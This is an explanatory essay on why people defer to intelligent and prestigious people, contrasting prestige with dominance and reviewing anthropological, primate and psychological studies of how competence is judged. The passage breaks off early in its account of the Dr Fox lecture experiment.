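# Do people defer to intelligence? Prestige, competence and the influence of admired experts

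## What it means to defer to someone's ability

Deference means giving another person's judgement or wishes more weight than one's own because of who that person is, rather than the reasons they give. People defer to parents, employers and police officers. They also defer a great deal to anyone they think capable, asking for advice, copying habits, repeating opinions and often letting that person take charge. Psychologists, anthropologists, sociologists and philosophers have studied deference, mostly in separate literatures. They all ask how far people defer to ability because it is evidence that someone is right, and how far because it gives that person rank.

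Suppose a man with a failing heart valve asks a friend, a renowned heart surgeon, whether to have the operation, and follows her advice. He is deferring to her ability, since she has seen hundreds of cases like his and he has seen none. At dinner a month later, the conversation turns to pensions, and he asks her about those too. Nobody has asked the pensions adviser at the table, who stops to listen to the surgeon along with everyone else.

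The man defers to the surgeon about the valve for information, because she is more likely than he is to be right. When he follows her on the pension, he seems to defer to rank, giving her opinion weight because she is held in high general esteem, whether or not that esteem has anything to do with pensions. But he may have reasoned that anyone clever enough to replace a heart valve has probably sorted out her own retirement. That inference would be weak, but it would still be about who is likely to be right, and nobody could tell from one dinner whether he had made it.

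People can also defer in both ways to the same person. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) describes followers who move their own opinions towards those of a person they admire, and who also go along with that person's wishes when they disagree, to seek favour. People can change their opinions in private, but going along with someone's wishes earns favour only if that person notices. A researcher who asks people in confidence what they think may therefore get a different answer from one who watches them in a meeting.

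### Rank, skill and intelligence

Status is a person's standing in a group, shown in the respect, attention and influence they get. Prestige is status that others give freely, usually for skill, knowledge or generosity. Dominance is status that someone gains by force, threat or control over what others need. The contrast in this form comes from *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001), which argued that people evolved to show respect to skilled people in return for the chance to learn from them.

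The surgeon has prestige at the dinner table, but in her own operating theatre she may also have dominance, because she can hold back a trainee's career. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about schoolteachers, who can control some pupils through reward and punishment while others respect them for their wisdom. Prestige and dominance are nearly independent across people, with an average correlation of −0.03 in the group's earlier work.

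The meaning of "status" varies between disciplines. Social psychologists mostly use it for respect and admiration, which is close to prestige. Personality psychologists use it more or less interchangeably with dominance and power, and evolutionary psychologists treat prestige and dominance as two types of status. A paper reporting that a trait raises "status" could therefore be about being admired or being feared, and the reader has to check what the researchers asked.

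Competence is ability at a particular task, as shown by performance. Intelligence is general mental ability, which is supposed to help with problems as different as heart valves and pensions. Researchers assess intelligence either by a test score (measured intelligence) or by how clever other people rate someone (perceived intelligence), and the two can differ. Only perceived intelligence can influence an onlooker directly, since hardly anybody knows a colleague's test score.

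Competence, too, can mean either ability or a reputation for it, and studies of prestige have sometimes confused the two. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, reviewed fieldwork from Fiji in which researchers asked whether "wise women" knew more about medicinal plants, and estimated a woman's knowledge by counting how many others named her as knowledgeable. That measure is almost certain to correlate with prestige, because a reputation for knowledge is a large part of prestige. A team working with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, avoided the problem by running an archery contest and measuring how strongly each man could pull a bow. Only direct measurements of ability like these can show whether people defer to ability or to a reputation for it.

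Competence is often hard to observe, so people judge it by indirect cues. Jiménez and Mesoudi call these cues first-order when they are found in the person, such as age, confidence or a job title, and second-order when they are found in how others treat the person, such as being watched or imitated. Sociologists use the related term *status characteristic* for an attribute, such as education or occupation, that a group links to higher or lower expected performance. Success bias is copying people whose good results one can see, whereas prestige bias is copying people whom others copy, watch or respect, even though the learner may not have seen their results.

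### Respecting, copying, believing, accepting as leader

Studies of deference measure at least four different things, and it's easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another. People can respect someone, meaning they think the person deserves admiration. They can also copy what the person does, believe what the person says, or accept the person as a leader who decides what the group does.

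People can respect someone's skill without giving him more influence. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe work by von Rueden and colleagues (2008) among the Tsimane, an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. Better hunters in one village enjoyed markedly more respect, but hunting skill had no effect on a man's influence when a community meeting had to resolve a dispute. Formal schooling and fluency in Spanish predicted that influence. The researchers suspected that the respect for hunters was left over from a time when the village depended on them more. Measuring either respect or influence alone would have given a misleading picture of how much hunting skill mattered in the village.

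People can also copy someone without believing them. A child may repeat a pointless step in a demonstration without having an opinion about whether it works. Passing on a message is different from both copying and believing. In an experiment by Jiménez and colleagues (2018), anti-vaccination messages did not spread better than others, but when they came from doctors they had a particularly strong effect on people's decisions about vaccination. The finding about doctors came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

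Leadership is the hardest of the four to interpret, because people can follow a leader without thinking she is right. Cheng and colleagues put 191 students who did not know each other into 36 groups. Each student privately ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and the group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, with a cash bonus for a good score. Afterwards the students rated one another. Students whom the others respected had more influence over the joint ranking, but so did students whom the others feared, and the feared students were not well liked. Influence over a group's decision is therefore poor evidence on its own that the group was deferring to ability.

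### The surgeon's reasons, her word and her office

The surgeon's friend defers to her only to the extent that he gives her conclusion extra weight because it is hers. If she shows him the scan and explains how the valve is leaking and what happens to a heart if the leak continues, and he follows her, then it is mostly the explanation that convinces him. The same explanation from a medical student should convince him just as well.

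The philosopher Linda Zagzebski drew this distinction sharply in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Baril's review of the book quotes two of Zagzebski's conditions. The first, content-independence, means that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite too. One way to check this for the surgeon's friend is to ask whether he would have skipped the operation if she had told him to. The second, preemption, means that the authority's belief replaces my own reasons on the question instead of being weighed with them.

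Preemption is demanding, and philosophers disagree about whether it is ever rational. The main argument for it appeals to track records. If the surgeon is right more often than her friend, he will do worse on average if he lets his own hunches pull him away from her verdict. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out this argument but rejects its conclusion. A reliable authority may not have considered everything the layperson knows. For example, the friend may remember that an anaesthetic once nearly killed him, and the surgeon may not have asked. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the surgeon's verdict counts for a lot but is weighed together with whatever other evidence the friend has. Most experiments on advice are easier to fit to this view, because they measure how far people move towards an adviser, and people rarely move all the way.

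Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone who has good grounds to think it more likely than themselves to reach the truth on a question. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, stresses that this status is narrow, holding only for a particular person, in some domain, at some time and with respect to some goal. The goal matters because one adviser may know more facts and another may understand them better. Jäger also distinguishes being an authority from being thought one. Some definitions require only that the follower believe the other person is far ahead, while others require that the person really be ahead. Under the belief-only definition, a charlatan is an authority to his followers, which sounds odd but fairly describes how they behave.

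Authority in this sense differs from the authority of an office. A trainee may hand a surgeon the instrument he asks for even if she thinks he has chosen the wrong one. Cheng and colleagues note that researchers usually tie power to positions that let the holder control other people's rewards and punishments. In 1959, the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven included both kinds of authority in a list of the sources of social power. "Expert power" was their name for the influence people have because others credit them with special knowledge, and they listed it separately from "legitimate power", which rests on a sense that one ought to obey. In practice the two can overlap, as in Jäger's example of a fire chief, who can give orders because she holds the post and who got the post because she knows about fires.

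The overlap has made some evidence unreliable. When another team asked Tsimane villagers to list the important men of the village and explain their choices, 72% of the nominations went to men with formal positions and only 2.5% cited knowledge, so the team had largely gathered a list of office-holders. Jiménez and Mesoudi raise a similar doubt about an experiment in which five-year-olds watched adults get a sticker out of a transparent box. The children copied useless steps, such as removing a bolt, more often when the demonstrator was their head teacher than when she was a stranger. But a head teacher is familiar to the children and in charge of them. In a later experiment, bystanders closely watched one unfamiliar woman and ignored another, and the children copied useless steps from both equally. The children in the first experiment may have been responding to the head teacher's position.

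### Three tests

Someone at the dinner table can nod out of either kind of deference. To tell which kind it is, one has to change the circumstances and see whether the person still nods. Three changes are the most useful for this.

Someone who defers to a heart surgeon for her information should listen to her less as the conversation moves away from hearts, whereas someone who defers to her rank should also listen to her on other subjects. Cheng and colleagues remark that an intelligent professor probably has little say over a recreational soccer team compared with its star player, as one would expect of people who want to win matches.

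Some deference outside a person's field still makes sense. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that general intelligence or perseverance could make one person good at many things, in which case success in one field is evidence of ability in another. A learner may also be unable to tell which of a hunter's habits bring in the meat, and so copy all of them, including carrying a lucky charm. The better version of the test therefore includes a specialist. A pensions adviser knows more about pensions than a surgeon does, however clever the surgeon is, so people who want information should turn to the adviser once they learn what he does. If they keep asking the surgeon, rank is the more likely explanation.

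People seeking information rely on reputation when they cannot see results. Once they can see the results, reputation should influence them less, and they should switch from prestige bias to success bias, in the terms above. People who defer to rank have no such reason to switch, because the person they defer to is still esteemed, however that person performs.

A few results can mislead, however. A good hunter comes home empty-handed on many days, and a surgeon who takes the hardest cases may lose more patients than a mediocre one who avoids them. A sensible observer would still give reputation some weight after seeing three or four outcomes, but much less after three hundred. Comparing short records with long ones is therefore a useful test, because people who defer for information should be less influenced by a famous name as the record grows.

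**Is influence proportionate to accuracy?** Jäger observes that if one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second. The second person would gain little by deferring. On a yes-or-no question, the two disagree only when exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, the first person is right in 53% of those cases (0.8 × 0.22, divided by 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.78), little better than a coin toss. If the second person is right only 60% of the time, the figure rises to 73%.

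In both cases the weaker judge does best to adopt the other's answer if he has nothing else to go on, but how confidently he adopts it and how much he would pay to hear it should differ. The difference is easier to see with numerical questions, because he can move part of the way towards the adviser's estimate. Psychologists measure how far he moves as the "weight of advice". If people defer for information, that weight should rise with the adviser's accuracy relative to their own. If they defer to rank, it should rise with the adviser's eminence, and they will give more weight to a famous adviser than to an equally accurate one who is not famous.

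Failing this test does not show that someone defers to rank, since people who care only about being right can still misjudge who is accurate. Experimenters can partly address this by telling participants each adviser's record. If a participant believes the figures, knows nothing else about either adviser, and still sides with the famous one whose record is worse, it is hard to describe him as looking for information.

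## Why people would come to admire and follow the skilled

People defer to a good hunter even when he threatens nobody, which is harder to explain than why they give way to someone who can hurt them. His admirers spend time and resources helping him with his work, bringing him gifts and praising him in public. Evolutionary anthropologists have tried to work out what the admirers get in return. The best-known answer is that they get to learn from him. Other researchers think they gain a useful ally, or a leader who makes the whole group's work go better. These answers lead to different predictions about whom people will defer to and when they will stop.

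### Paying to learn

According to the "information goods" theory in *The evolution of prestige*, skilled people offer others knowledge. Humans learn most of what they need to survive from one another, so whom they learn from matters a great deal. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) sets out the theory in three steps, each creating the conditions for the next.

A girl in a band of foragers who wants to become a hunter may have several adults who could teach her, some much better than others. She will eat better if she copies the best of them than if she copies whoever is nearest. Natural selection would therefore have favoured learners who ranked adults by skill.

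Other children want to learn from the best hunter too, and he can't take all of them along. The girl has to give him a reason to put up with her, so she helps him with his projects, gives him presents, speaks well of him and lets him have his say. In return she gets to watch him closely for a long time, which learning a complicated skill requires. *The evolution of prestige* calls this behaviour sycophantic.

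Once many learners behave like this, a newcomer can learn from watching them. A boy who joins the band from elsewhere, and has never seen any of its members hunt, can see which hunter the others gather round and imitate. He can join them and benefit from judgements that took them months to form. This is prestige bias, and it helps him only if enough of the people he watches have judged the hunter's skill for themselves.

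A learner can't tell which of a skilled person's habits contribute to his success, so she copies nearly all of them. Henrich and colleagues use this copying in "bundles" to explain why skilled people also influence others on matters outside their skill.

Jiménez and Mesoudi list eleven predictions from this theory and related work. Skilled people should have prestige, and so should older people, who have had longer to learn. Others should watch them, seek their company and copy them. People should rely on prestige most when they are young or new to a task, and when they can't easily see who is succeeding.

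People should behave differently towards a dominant person than towards a prestigious one. Someone who fears a man has reason to watch him from a distance, whereas someone who wants to learn from him needs to get close. A prestigious person can't force anyone to stay, so he does well to be pleasant. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two businessmen who both reached the top of their industries. Henry Ford II humiliated his employees and told those who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." Warren Buffett steers his executives gently, and business leaders travel to Nebraska to ask for his advice.

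### Respect and fear in the same group

Cheng and colleagues designed their moon-landing experiment to settle a dispute about people like Ford. Some psychologists held that adults gain influence only by seeming competent and useful to their group, not by bullying. If so, being feared should have given students no extra influence once the researchers controlled for how much others respected them. Other psychologists held that hierarchies rest on intimidation, in which case respect shouldn't have mattered.

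The 36 groups each had four to six members, all of the same sex. After the discussion, each student rated every other member on eight statements about dominance, such as "I am afraid of him/her", and eight about prestige, such as "I respect and admire him/her". The researchers measured influence in three ways. They asked the group members who had led the task, asked two assistants who had watched the videos the same question, and calculated how close the group's final ranking of the 15 items was to each student's private ranking.

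| Correlation with the group's ratings of a student | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, in the eyes of the group | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, in the eyes of the two assistants | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much the group liked the student | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige were unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), and each predicted influence when the researchers accounted for the other, so both camps were partly right.

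The gap between the top and third rows of the table matters more for the question of deference. Dominance and prestige together explained 84% of the variation in how influential students seemed to the group, but only 12% of the variation in how closely the group's final ranking matched each student's private one. The researchers suggest that people resist overturning a decision they have made in private. The second measure is also crude, because a student whose private ranking happened to resemble everyone else's would have scored as influential without persuading anybody.

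Cause and effect are also uncertain, because the students rated one another only after the discussion. Group members tended to like the people they saw as influential, but the assistants' ratings of how likeable each student was were not clearly related to influence. The researchers suspect that some group members had talked themselves into liking whoever had led them. They could have talked themselves into respecting their leaders in the same way.

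In a further study, 59 other students wore eye-trackers and watched two minutes of clips from the discussions. They looked longer at people they found dominant and at people they found prestigious. Each extra point on the dominance scale went with 2.1 more seconds of looking, and each extra point on the prestige scale with 1.9, after allowing for how much each person talked and where he or she sat. So if the newcomer in the information-goods story simply follows everyone's gaze, he may attach himself to someone they fear. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich accept that people can mistake signs of dominance for signs of prestige.

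The students had no prospect of an apprenticeship, so the experiment didn't test why people respect the skilled. If they deferred to the person who seemed to know most about the moon, they probably did so for the cash bonus.

### What else respect might buy

The heart surgeon's trainees fit the information-goods theory well. They follow her around the hospital and put up with her moods because they want to learn to do what she does. Her friend with the leaking valve admires her at least as much, but he doesn't want to learn surgery.

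Price and Van Vugt (2014) think followers give leaders respect in return for the services they provide. Garfield, Hubbard and Hagen (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Leadership*, group this idea with theories about how leaders help people work together, and describe a mathematical version by Hooper and colleagues (2010). In that model, people who are willing to lead compete by naming the share of the proceeds they would take, and the group chooses the lowest bidder. The leader then punishes anyone who shirks. The others no longer have to monitor one another, which in a large group can be worth more to them than the leader's share.

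If people respect someone in return for what he does for the group, their respect should depend on how much he does and end when he stops. They needn't copy him. The information-goods theory implies instead that a hunter who teaches well but shares little meat should keep his admirers, and that the people with the most left to learn should admire him most.

Chapais (2015) doubts that prestige began with humans. As Garfield and colleagues summarise his argument, chimpanzees and other primates groom one another and share food to build alliances, and low-ranking animals are drawn to high-ranking ones. He sees the generosity of human leaders and the attraction of beginners to experts as later forms of the same behaviour. On this view, competent people are valuable as allies. If he is right, other primates should have something like prestige, and people with many allies should rank highly even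 if they have little to teach.

Henrich and colleagues extend the information-goods theory. If followers copy a leader's habits in bundles, they will copy his generosity along with his way of making arrows, so being generous can leave him better off. Suppose each contribution to a shared task uses one unit of the giver's food and produces three, which a group of five splits equally. A leader who contributes alone gets 0.6 back and ends up 0.4 worse off. If two of the other four copy him, the three contributions produce nine units, everyone gets 1.8, and he ends up 0.8 better off. The two who gave nothing end up 1.8 better off, so the arrangement depends on followers copying him without calculating whether they would gain more by giving nothing.

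This explanation works only if followers actually copy the leader. In the models that Henrich and colleagues built, followers who went along with a leader only out of deference produced little cooperation. The explanation therefore predicts that followers will adopt the leader's way of behaving as their own, which they would not need to do if they were deferring only in return for a service or to keep an ally happy. Natural selection in these models favoured generosity in leaders only when groups were fairly small.

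A single leader can attract followers for several of these reasons at once. In parts of Melanesia, a "Big Man" holds no office and must win followers through gardening, oratory, magic or bravery in war. He organises his followers' work and gives away the proceeds, which puts other people in his debt. His main sphere of influence rarely exceeds 80 people. Henrich and colleagues suggest that an inner core follows him for his skill and knowledge, or because they are his kin. People further out value what his followers can do for them, and those on the edge comply because his followers could be turned against them.

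### Hunters, Spanish speakers and allies

The Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon offer a chance to compare these explanations, because the skills that help a village there have been changing. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Male Social Status in an Amazonian Society*, von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2008) used rankings of photographs to measure men's standing in four ways: success in a fight, getting one's way in a group, influence over the whole community, and respect. Good hunters had respect, while schooled Spanish speakers had influence. This contrast held when the researchers considered the various predictors together, and familiarity with the outside world brought a man no extra respect.

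Neither of the two main theories explains both halves of this result. The information-goods theory explains why hunters were respected, but it also predicts that respected people will be persuasive, and the hunters weren't. The researchers suggest that the respect was left over from older times. They may be right, but a time lag could explain almost any mismatch between respect and usefulness. Their explanation would be more convincing if younger villagers respected hunters less than their parents did.

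The service theory easily explains why the Spanish speakers had influence, since they could deal with outsiders on everyone's behalf. But if people give respect in return for services, these men should have been getting more of it. It looks more like people deferred to them for information on the particular matters they understood.

One result in von Rueden's thesis, *The acquisition of social status by males in small-scale human societies*, favours Chapais. Physical size best predicted which Tsimane men could win a fight, but support from allies, whether or not they were relatives, best predicted the other three measures of status. However, influential men also attract allies, so this correlation can't show which came first. Von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2011), in *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, found that both dominant and prestigious men received support from allies and deference from competitors.

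In the 2011 study, high-status Tsimane men didn't receive more food than their peers, so if others were rewarding them, it was with support and deference. Prestigious men had more surviving children than other men, partly because they married women who started having children younger. That helps to explain why a man would want prestige, but not why others would give it to him.

### Do chimpanzees copy the prestigious?

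The information-goods theory treats prestige as probably unique to humans, because other animals learn much less by imitation. If Chapais is right, our nearest relatives should have something like it. Horner, Proctor and colleagues looked for it in two captive groups of chimpanzees near Atlanta (*Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees*, 2010).

In each group, the researchers trained two female chimpanzees to pick up plastic tokens and put them in a container in exchange for food. One female was older and high-ranking, and had introduced new behaviour to the group before. The other was younger and low-ranking, and had never done so. One used a spotted container and the other a striped one ten metres away, and the researchers swapped the containers between the groups in case the chimpanzees preferred one pattern. The rest of the group could watch both females for 20 minutes a day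 over ten days. The two females in each group gave the same number of demonstrations, 33 in one group and 46 in the other, and earned the same reward.

When the other chimpanzees got tokens of their own, they put significantly more of them into the container the older female had used. They had sat no further from her than from the younger one, which makes it less likely that they were copying her out of fear. The researchers saw no aggression over which container any chimpanzee chose.

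This is decent evidence that chimpanzees care whom they copy, but the sample was small. Only eight animals favoured one container over the other, and there were just two pairs of demonstrators. The older female also differed from the younger one in rank and track record. An observer who remembered that her earlier tricks had led to food had a much stronger reason to copy her than one who knew only her rank. Horner and colleagues acknowledge that further experiments would have to separate the effects of age, rank and track record. One such experiment could use a low-ranking female with a good record as a demonstrator.

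### Does a reputation for skill track skill?

The information-goods theory works only if learners who follow prestige end up with skilled people more often than not. Researchers have often tested this by asking people who is good at something, but their answers can't establish whether the people they name are actually skilled.

A study of three Fijian villages, which Jiménez and Mesoudi review, mapped whom people would choose to learn from about fishing, growing yams and medicinal plants. It measured prestige in each field as a reputation for success in one of the others, and people with such a reputation were more likely to be chosen as teachers, as the theory predicts. Older people were also more likely to be chosen in some fields, particularly medicinal plants. The study's researchers reasoned that anyone can see a yam harvest but few people can tell whether a remedy worked, so villagers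 use age as a sign of knowledge instead.

These networks are good evidence about whom people want to learn from, but they don't show that the villagers chose well. Suppose a woman once gave a herb to a sick child who would have recovered anyway. The grateful mother tells her neighbours, the neighbours start asking the woman for advice, and other people notice them doing it. A few years later the whole village calls her a wise woman. If a researcher asks who knows most about plants, the villagers will name her, even if she can't tell which plants are medicinal.

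Interviewing more villagers wouldn't help, because they have been listening to one another. But a learner gains nothing by copying this woman, and natural selection could have favoured copying prestigious people only if doing so usually brought some real benefit. Jiménez and Mesoudi therefore expect prestige to be more closely related to perceived success than to actual success.

Chellappoo (2021) objects that people who choose good teachers may not be following an evolved bias towards the prestigious. Someone who wants bigger yams might just work out that the man with the biggest yams is the person to ask. She examined two studies that other researchers cite as evidence of prestige bias, and argued that neither clearly supports it over this kind of goal-directed choice.

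Testing people's ability directly is better, provided the test has right answers. The team that asked Tsimane villagers to list their important men also asked whether each of 15 plants had medicinal uses, and found no significant link between plant knowledge and prestige. But they counted the most common answer as correct, so a healer who knew something her neighbours didn't would have lost marks. Most of the important men also held office, so the result is weak evidence against the theory.

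The most informative study found that Hadza men's reputations as hunters at least partly reflect their skill. *A Noisy Signal* (Stibbard-Hawkes, Attenborough and Marlowe, 2018) compared the men's reputations with their performance on four tasks. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi's summary, men with better reputations were better shots, could pull a stronger bow and knew more about animal calls, though they didn't have sharper eyesight. Both reputation and success rose with age and then fell, which fits a skill that peaks somewhere between 40 and 55.

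Reputation tracks skill imperfectly. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues concluded that hunting reputations are too noisy to be the honest signal of a man's hidden qualities that some anthropologists had proposed. But a learner can benefit from a much less accurate guide. Suppose that reputation and skill both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration. A newcomer who always picked the better-regarded of two hunters would then pick the better hunter two-thirds of the time. This would be an unreliable way to find the best hunter of all, but it beats choosing at random and takes almost no effort.

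Luck causes some of the noise, and in some places people deliberately add more. Henrich and colleagues describe hunters in the Kalahari who stop hunting for a while after a few successes in a row to avoid envy. They also share arrowheads, and a kill belongs to the arrowhead's owner, not the man who shot the animal. When a hunter brings in meat, his companions insult it to keep him humble. People there still give a skilled hunter's opinion a little extra weight, but they try to keep that influence from turning into rank.

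### Leaders whom nobody seems to copy

Garfield and colleagues tested the theories of leadership against a much wider range of societies. They started from a standard sample of 60 cultures and found more than 1,000 passages about leadership in anthropologists' writings, covering 58 societies. They recorded whether each passage contained evidence on each of 24 points, such as whether people feared the leader, whether he was an expert at anything and whether his followers imitated him.

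Leaders in these passages were commonly respected experts who gave advice. There was less support for the idea that they led by intimidation. Evidence was mixed for the theory that leaders punish shirkers, although leaders did commonly improve the group's joint efforts. Many leaders also seemed to have high "neural capital", a term for knowledge and mental ability, which fits the geneticist James Neel's proposal that mental agility mattered most in a headman. However, this finding relies on what people told the anthropologists or what the anthropologists themselves thought of the leader.

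There was very little evidence of followers copying their leaders. This is a problem for the information-goods theory, in which people give respect in return for a chance to copy. Incomplete records may partly explain the result, since an anthropologist describing how a headman settled a quarrel had no particular reason to mention that boys had copied the way he feathered his arrows. The passages are also about leaders, who aren't always the people from whom others learn a craft. But the same writers did mention leaders' expertise and advice, so incomplete records are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The finding is stronger evidence against the theory as an account of leadership than as an account of why apprentices admire their teachers.

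Garfield and colleagues suggest that leaders provide high-quality decisions, among other "computational services". Followers benefit from an expert's thinking without having to learn to think the same way. They would still be deferring in exchange for information, but they wouldn't need to copy the expert. This also describes the surgeon's friend, who wants to know whether to have the operation and doesn't much mind how she works it out. He is worse off than a hunter's apprentice in one respect, because he has to judge her ability before he sees the result, while the apprentice will learn how good the hunter is over years of working beside him.

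## How people judge who is capable

The surgeon's friend couldn't judge her skill by watching her operate, because a mediocre surgeon's operation would look much the same to him. To tell good stitching from bad, he would have to know a fair amount about surgery, and then he would need her expertise less. Anyone looking for a person more skilled than themselves has some version of this problem.

Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested how well people judge others' ability in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They gave Cornell students a grammar test, and some weeks later asked the best and worst quarters to mark five other students' papers. The best students' marks correlated on average at 0.66 with the papers' true scores, compared with 0.37 for the worst students. The best students then raised their estimates of how they compared with everyone else, but the worst students didn't lower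 their own estimates, even though they had just read several papers better than theirs.

Some claims get easier to check with time. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of an eclipse. Someone who knows no astronomy can't predict the next one, but can go outside on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. The surgeon's friend can't wait for a result, so he relies on first-order cues such as her confidence and her title. Jiménez and Mesoudi say such cues mislead people because the link between a cue and real ability changes with the task and the place, and because people can fake the cues they produce themselves.

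### Confidence and talking first

Confidence is some guide to competence, if only because people who know nothing about a subject struggle to talk about it for long. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan (2014) pooled 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between how good people thought they were at something and how well they did it. If both follow a bell curve, someone who always picks the more confident of two people will pick the more capable one about 59% of the time. In practice the figure may be lower, because people who want a job or a following can easily exaggerate their confidence.

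Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff studied what happens when the confident people in a group are no more capable than the rest (*Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?*, 2009). They used "dominance" to mean a tendency to speak and act assertively, which doesn't have to involve threats. In the first of their two studies, as described in Dice's *Does Dominant Equal Competent* (2009), 17 teams of four students had 45 minutes to design either an environmental charity or a commercial website, with $400 for the winning team. The students then rated one another's influence and competence. Assertive students got higher competence ratings from their teammates and from outsiders who watched recordings of the sessions.

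A plan for a website has no right answer, so the assertive students might really have had better ideas. In the second study, the groups solved maths problems, and the researchers had the students' scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. According to TIME (2009), the students who emerged as leaders and got the highest ratings for competence had given the most answers, but not the most correct answers. In 94% of cases the group settled on the first answer proposed.

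Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* reports that the leaders' SAT scores were on average the same as everyone else's. Anderson's explanation in the article is that dominant people "jumped in first and nobody questioned what they said". According to his figures in Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, the most assertive quarter of students gave answers 63% of the time and the least assertive quarter 36%, though the two groups were equally competent.

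Accepting the first answer can be reasonable, since the person who solves a problem fastest will often speak first. The students also had little time to judge each other's ability, and their scores probably varied less than the general public's, which made differences harder to notice. But they mostly didn't check the answers, although anyone could have done so with a pencil.

This seems to clash with the moon-landing experiment, in which the students whom others found dominant were no more respected than anyone else. *Dominance and Prestige*, a review of research on the two, reports that prestigious people in such groups gained influence through the substance of their contributions, while dominant people apparently gained it by talking more and being more assertive. Those listeners could evidently tell the difference. The most likely explanation for the clash is that the moon-landing questionnaire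 asked about fear. A student can always answer first without frightening anyone, and perhaps people mistake assertiveness for ability only when it is friendly.

### People who believe their own act

*A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), by Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy, reports six studies of people who think they are better than they are. In one, 242 business students marked the items they recognised on a list of historical names, events and books. The researchers had invented some of the items, such as "Queen Shaddock", so students who marked these were overestimating their knowledge. At the end of the term, the students who had marked the most invented items had the highest status in their project teams.

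In another of the studies, overconfident people talked more, sounded surer, offered more information and seemed more relaxed, all of which made them look competent. In two further studies, people who wanted status more became more overconfident, including those whose desire for it the researchers had deliberately raised. Listeners who watch for signs of lying would have trouble catching overconfident people, because they really believe their claims, such as having heard of Queen Shaddock.

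### Titles, clothes and age

A medical degree takes years to earn, so the title "doctor" is a good sign that someone knows more medicine than a layperson, but it is little help in judging which of two doctors is better. Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues (2018) compared older Americans treated in hospital by graduates of higher-ranked and lower-ranked medical schools, and found little or no difference in 30-day death rates. Jiménez and Mesoudi list degrees from universities such as Oxford and Harvard among the cues that confer prestige, but the university's name may add little information about competence once everyone has passed the same professional exams.

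Over the telephone, a person can claim a title without having earned it. In an experiment by Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966), an unknown "Dr Smith" rang 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label. Twenty-one began to comply before an observer stepped in. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only two of 18 complied. Nurses may obey a doctor because of his position, so neither experiment measures only trust in his knowledge. Still, the title had much less effect on nurses who could compare the order with what they already knew.

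People can make themselves look competent even more easily by changing their clothes. DongWon Oh, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2020) showed people photographs of faces above clothes that looked slightly richer or poorer. The same face seemed more competent above the richer clothes, even when people saw it for about an eighth of a second, and even when the researchers told them to ignore the clothes. Income has some connection with ability, but people can borrow clothes that make them look richer. What impresses people also depends on the audience. Jiménez and Mesoudi remark that a suit would do little to impress people in the punk scene, but a multicoloured Mohawk might.

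Age is much harder to fake, and even young children can use it. Whether older people perform better depends on the work. Tsugawa's group found that among older Americans treated in hospital by general physicians, 10.8% died within 30 days if the physician was under 40 and 12.1% if the physician was 60 or over, after adjusting for differences between the patients. For surgeons, the death rate fell slightly with age, from 6.6% to 6.3%. Among physicians who treated many patients, the physician's age made no clear difference.

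These are observational studies, and the surgical gap is tiny. But they fit Jiménez and Mesoudi's suggestion that age is a good cue only where knowledge changes slowly. Where it changes fast, older people may have spent decades learning things that no longer help, as with older Tsimane who know the forest well but speak little Spanish.

### Can strangers tell who is intelligent?

Strangers can judge intelligence better than chance, especially when they can hear the person. For *Thin Slices of Behavior as Cues of Personality and Intelligence*, Peter Borkenau and colleagues (2004) filmed 600 people doing 15 short tasks and showed the clips to strangers, whose ratings of intelligence strongly predicted the test scores of the people filmed. One of the most revealing tasks was reading short sentences aloud. Reading well draws on vocabulary and comprehension, which intelligence tests also measure,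 and a poor reader can't easily fake it.

People judge intelligence much less accurately from faces. Karel Kleisner, Veronika Chvátalová and Jaroslav Flegr (2014) asked 160 people to rate photographs of 80 students. The ratings were related to measured intelligence for the men but not for the women. The raters shared an idea of what a clever face looks like, but the facial shapes they associated with intelligence weren't linked to higher test scores. The study included only 40 students of each sex, so the result for men needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

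An accurate cue to intelligence can lose its value once people know about it. In *Appearing Smart* (2007), Nora Murphy asked some people to try to seem intelligent during a conversation. People who looked at their partner more while speaking tended to score higher on the intelligence test, and observers tended to rate them as more intelligent. But those trying to seem intelligent also did this more, and people can do it regardless of how intelligent they are.

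### The Dr Fox lecture

In the early 1970s, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture 11 psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers who trained other people. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He spoke on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. The researchers had coached him to fill the talk with invented words, contradictions and jokes, and to answer questions the same way.

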